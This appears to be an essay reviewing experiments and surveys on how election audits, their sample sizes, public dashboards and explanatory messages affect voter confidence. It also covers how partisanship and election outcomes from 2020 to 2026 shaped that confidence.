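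Participants favored counties that posted their audits publicly and avoided those that kept them private, and these were the largest effects in the experiment. They also preferred audits of 10% of votes to audits of 1%, and audits by an outside contractor to audits by state or local officials. The size of the discrepancy had no consistent effect. Participants somewhat favored counties with a discrepancy of 10 ballots, but discrepancies of 0 or 100 ballots did not affect their choices.

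Jaffe and colleagues find this last result reassuring, because voters didn't punish an election that named the right winner over a few miscounted votes. They conclude that officials don't need to fear publishing small errors. There is a good argument for this view. If an audit has properly confirmed the winner, a difference of 100 ballots doesn't change who should take office, and trust in the outcome shouldn't fall much.

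But trust that ignores errors doesn't depend on how well the machines count. Participants didn't know the margin or the number of votes, so they couldn't tell whether 100 misread ballots could change the result. That many could easily decide a school board race but almost never a presidential one. The share audited matters too. If auditors find 100 misread ballots in a 1% sample, the whole county may have about 10,000, compared with about 1,000 if the sample is 10%. Someone whose trust was warranted would consider the margin, the number of votes and the share audited, and a large discrepancy would also make her wonder whether the machines will count the next election accurately.

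To avoid misleading people about actual elections, the researchers used only discrepancies of 0, 10 and 100, since real audits seldom find more. Their results therefore can't show whether trust would fall after an alarming audit. To find out, an experimenter could describe a clearly labeled fictional audit showing that a county's reported winner had lost. If people trusted that county's machines as much as any other's, their trust would not depend on what audits find.

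The three features that affected confidence differ in how much they reveal about an election. Public release is a fairly good sign, since publishing is riskier for an office whose count has problems. An outside contractor is a good sign only if it is competent and independent. After the 2020 election, Republican legislators in Arizona hired the company Cyber Ninjas to review ballots, and Democrats attacked the review as partisan. In the experiment, Republicans and independents strongly preferred outside contractors, while Democrats trusted them less.

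The share of votes audited is a poor guide to the strength of an audit. One percent of 3 million ballots is 30,000, far more than a contest with a 10-point margin needs, while 10% of 2,000 is only 200. The public prefers audits that check a large share of votes, which is a problem for risk-limiting audits because their main advantage is that they can check a small one.

### When the sample looks too small

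In Denver, an audit of the 2020 election examined 523 ballots out of about 394,000 votes, for a risk limit of 4%. Dalela and colleagues suspected that numbers like these would make voters less confident, and in March 2021 they tested this on 105 US residents. Participants read about an imaginary election with about 3 million voters and a winning margin of between 0 and 20 points. When told that officials would hand-check a sample of ballots, 70% of participants thought this would or might strengthen their confidence in the result.

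Participants then learned how many ballots the auditors had checked, between 51 and 2,372 depending on the margin, and read that the auditors were 99% certain of the outcome. The share with a positive view fell to 44%, and the share with a negative view rose from 17% to 45%. The researchers had earlier asked people for the smallest number of ballots that auditors should check, and the median answer was 6.9% of the total, or about 200,000. Of the 83 people who gave a usable answer, 12 wanted a full recount and only five named a number as low as the one the audit required.

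These percentages are rough, because the study had only 105 participants and no control group that answered the question twice without seeing the sample size. Still, the drop in trust is large enough to take seriously. It was also unwarranted, because the samples were as large as the mathematics required. The error is understandable, since few people know that the size of the electorate hardly affects how large a sample an audit needs. An office that publishes the sample size without explaining this may lose trust.

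Officials could also check more ballots than they need. Ottoboni and colleagues propose that poll workers select about 1% of ballots at random on election night, before anyone knows the margin. They calculate that if the reported results of the 2016 presidential election were correct, a 1% sample would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the outcome in 42 states. Voters might still not be satisfied, since participants in Jaffe and colleagues' study tended to avoid counties that audited only 1%.

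### Showing people how the check works

The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* describes an experiment with more than 6,000 Americans, conducted between October 25 and November 4, 2024. Some saw a one-page graphic based on a real jurisdiction's audit, which explained the process, the results or both. Others saw a graphic about recycling. All the audit graphics raised confidence in that jurisdiction's elections. The one that broke the process into simple steps raised it most, and the one that focused on results raised it least. Independents responded more than members of either party.

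People's confidence in their local, state and national elections did not change. Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026), in *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments*, found a similar pattern when they tested a message from Stephen Richer, then the recorder of Maricopa County, Arizona. In October 2024 they showed some of 4,538 Americans a television interview in which Richer explained how the county protects its vote count. Others saw him say nearly the same words in a public service announcement, and a control group saw a car commercial.

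Both videos raised confidence in Maricopa's count by about 0.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, or roughly 9% of the scale's length. The article about veterans raised confidence in the same county by about 3% of the length of its own scale. An explanation of real protections may therefore work better than an irrelevant cue, though the two experiments used different questions and samples. Trust in state elections didn't change, and only the interview had a detectable, though very small, effect on trust in national elections.

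This lack of spillover is desirable, because proof that Maricopa counts ballots properly is little evidence about Wisconsin. An election office can reasonably use such messages to raise trust in its own elections, but a national campaign can't expect one county's audit to reassure people about the whole country.

The difference between local and national trust may also explain a null result in a poll published three years after the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. Sosland's *Three Years After the Insurrection, Voters Are Not Confident About Election Security* reported that Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked voters about the security of future elections, gave them three short messages, and asked again. One message covered audits of machine counts, one covered checks that the number of ballots matches the poll books, and one described a system that states share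 to remove ineligible voters from their rolls.

| | Confident before | Confident after |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 56% | 58% |
| Democrats | 82% | 84% |
| Independents | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | 32% | 32% |

None of these changes was larger than the margin of error. The question was about confidence in American elections in general, and the local messages also had little or no effect on that. People may also have repeated their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide a small change. So the two kinds of evidence don't really conflict. Concrete explanations raise confidence in the place they describe, and general descriptions barely affect confidence in elections as a whole.

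A third approach lets people look at the ballots. In Leon County, Florida, researchers worked with the election office to build a public online dashboard that shows audit results and images of individual ballots, with private information removed. Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, randomly assigned 2,439 Florida voters across two surveys to see this dashboard, their own county's audit report or nothing. They concluded that seeing an audit can raise confidence, that the format matters, and that the interactive dashboard showed promise. They also plan to test whether the effects depend on the quality of the audit report, which would help show whether the added trust is warranted.

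A dashboard also gives skeptics something they can check. Even if hardly anyone does, an official who misreported the count would risk one of them noticing. But a ballot image shows only what a scanner recorded, so it can't replace a check of the paper ballots.

### Explaining safeguards to counter false claims

Voter confidence is hard to judge because nobody can say exactly how much of it people should have. Belief in false claims about fraud is a better test because such belief is wrong. Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab* describes three experiments that Brian Fogarty and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2025. They tested "prebunking", which means giving people accurate information before they encounter a false claim.

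The first experiment included nearly 3,800 Americans before the 2022 midterms, and the second included more than 2,900 Brazilians after that year's presidential election. Some participants were warned about conspiracy theories and then read how officials secure the vote, while others read something unrelated to voting. This prebunking worked in both countries, especially among the people most skeptical of election security.

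In the third experiment, the researchers gave 2,000 of the American participants the same kind of information with or without the warning. In the control group, 19.5% believed the false claims, compared with 12.3% of those who read the warning and the facts, and 10.6% of those who read only the facts. The facts alone cut false beliefs by almost half. Fogarty credits "genuinely novel information", such as how officials protect ballots at each stage.

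The 2024 Texas messages worked less well, since conservative voters who read them did not change their beliefs about noncitizen voting. Perhaps the messages contained less new information, or noncitizen voting had become too central to the campaign for a short message to change minds.

Outside experts praised the design of the 2025 experiments but doubted that the effects would be as large in a real campaign. Voters hear false claims repeatedly on television and talk radio and from the president, and may see one correction. Nathan Walter, who studies communication at Northwestern University, told the magazine, "Eating one protein shake doesn't counter all the cheeseburgers you had." The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky objected that the US government could no longer act as a good-faith source. The American messages came from a Department of Homeland Security web page that the Trump administration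 has since deleted.

Survey experiments also make sure that participants notice the message. Boudreau and colleagues paid participants between $1.50 and $3.86 and checked that they remembered it. A county that posts the same video can't make anyone watch it, and the people who choose to watch are probably not the most skeptical. If a video raises confidence by 0.27 points among those who see it and 2% of voters see it, average confidence among all the county's voters rises by about 0.005 points.

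### Whose side won

In Jaffe and colleagues' first experiment, the audit message people read explained 0.6% of the variation in their confidence that the right candidate had won. The message and their party together explained 33.5%. The prompt described a race that a Democrat had won, which would have reminded many people of 2020.

According to the MIT Election Data and Science Lab, the strongest influence on voters' confidence is whether their candidate won. After the 2000 and 2004 elections, Republicans were about 20 percentage points more likely than Democrats to be very confident that their own vote was counted as they intended. Democrats became more confident than Republicans when Barack Obama won in 2008, and Republican confidence recovered when Donald Trump won in 2016. In 2020 the gap reached 32 points in the Democrats' favor, the largest so far. The lab attributes this to Trump's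 efforts to cast doubt on the results.

The 2024 election provides the most detailed evidence. *Contingent Confidence* (Clinton 2025) uses daily surveys totaling more than 48,000 interviews between mid-October and mid-December, and a panel of 6,000 voters interviewed before and after the election. As soon as the networks projected Trump's victory, Republicans' confidence in the national count rose by 31 points, or 123%, which implies a rise from about 25% to 56%. Democrats' confidence fell by 12 points, or 16%, from about 75%.

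Vote counting did not change that night. People's confidence in their own state's count also moved in the same direction, even though states use different procedures. The most committed partisans changed their minds the most. Clinton suggests they were reasoning toward the conclusion they wanted, since questioning the process is easier than accepting that voters rejected their side.

Some of the change may be more logical than it looks. A Republican might have thought the count was as likely to be rigged by Democrats as honest, and given Trump a 50% chance of winning an honest count and a 10% chance of winning a rigged one. By Bayes' rule, Trump's victory should lower the voter's belief in rigging from 50% to 17%. That reasoning is sound, but it starts from a suspicion for which the voter had no good evidence. The voter's new trust also isn't based on how accurately the machines count.

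Party leaders probably affect how far confidence falls after a loss. Trump refused to accept defeat in 2020, while Kamala Harris conceded promptly in 2024. The share of Democrats confident in the national count after their 2024 loss was about twice the share of Republicans after theirs in 2020. Clinton cautions that he can't separate people's reaction to the result from their reaction to what leaders said about it. Supporters of the two parties may also respond to defeat differently.

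Among the local politicians and officials in his surveys, only Republicans followed the same pattern. Their confidence rose by 106% after Trump's victory, while Democratic officeholders' confidence hardly changed. Within each party, the people who run elections were more confident than other local politicians and voters. They know the process best, but they also have a stake in believing that they run it well.

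Before the 2026 midterms, Democrats were the ones losing confidence in elections. The share of Democrats and Democratic leaners who expected a fair and accurate election fell from 81% in 2022 to 77% in 2024 and 58% in July 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). AP's *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026) described voters who feared that Trump would intimidate people at the polls or seize ballots. The FBI's seizure of ballots in Fulton County gave this fear some basis, but these voters feared federal interference rather than inaccurate scanners.

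Democrats then won both houses of Congress. For the States United Democracy Center's *Survey*, YouGov interviewed the same 1,222 Americans just before and just after the election. The share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%, while the share of Republicans who were only slightly or not at all confident rose from 34% to 39%. The result was relevant to Democrats' confidence, because it showed that whatever interference they had feared did not stop their party from winning. But an equally well-run election that their party lost would probably have reassured them much less.

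Van Green's *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (2026) reports a larger Pew survey that included 7,692 people who said they had voted. The table groups them by the party of the House candidate they chose. The figures come from *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026).

| Voters who said that… | Voted Democratic | Voted Republican |
|---|---|---|
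| Officials ran the elections well nationwide | 97% | 63% |
| They were confident in the count of their own vote | 98% | 81% |
| They were confident in the nationwide count of votes cast in person | 97% | 76% |
| They were confident in the nationwide count of mail ballots | 94% | 44% |

Only 41% of Republican voters were confident in the mail count after the 2022 midterms (last row), even though their party won the House. Years of claims about mail fraud by Republican leaders are a more likely cause than losing. Personal experience of voting by mail did not produce the same doubt, since 91% of all mail voters were confident that their own ballot was counted accurately, about the same as the 90% of in-person voters.

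An audit of the count can't do much about this distrust if people are worried about who filled out the mail ballots. Auditors can see which candidate is marked on a ballot, but not whether the right voter marked it. A Republican who doubts other people's mail ballots would need evidence about signature checks, such as the Cobb County review of 15,118 envelopes, and a risk-limiting audit doesn't provide it.
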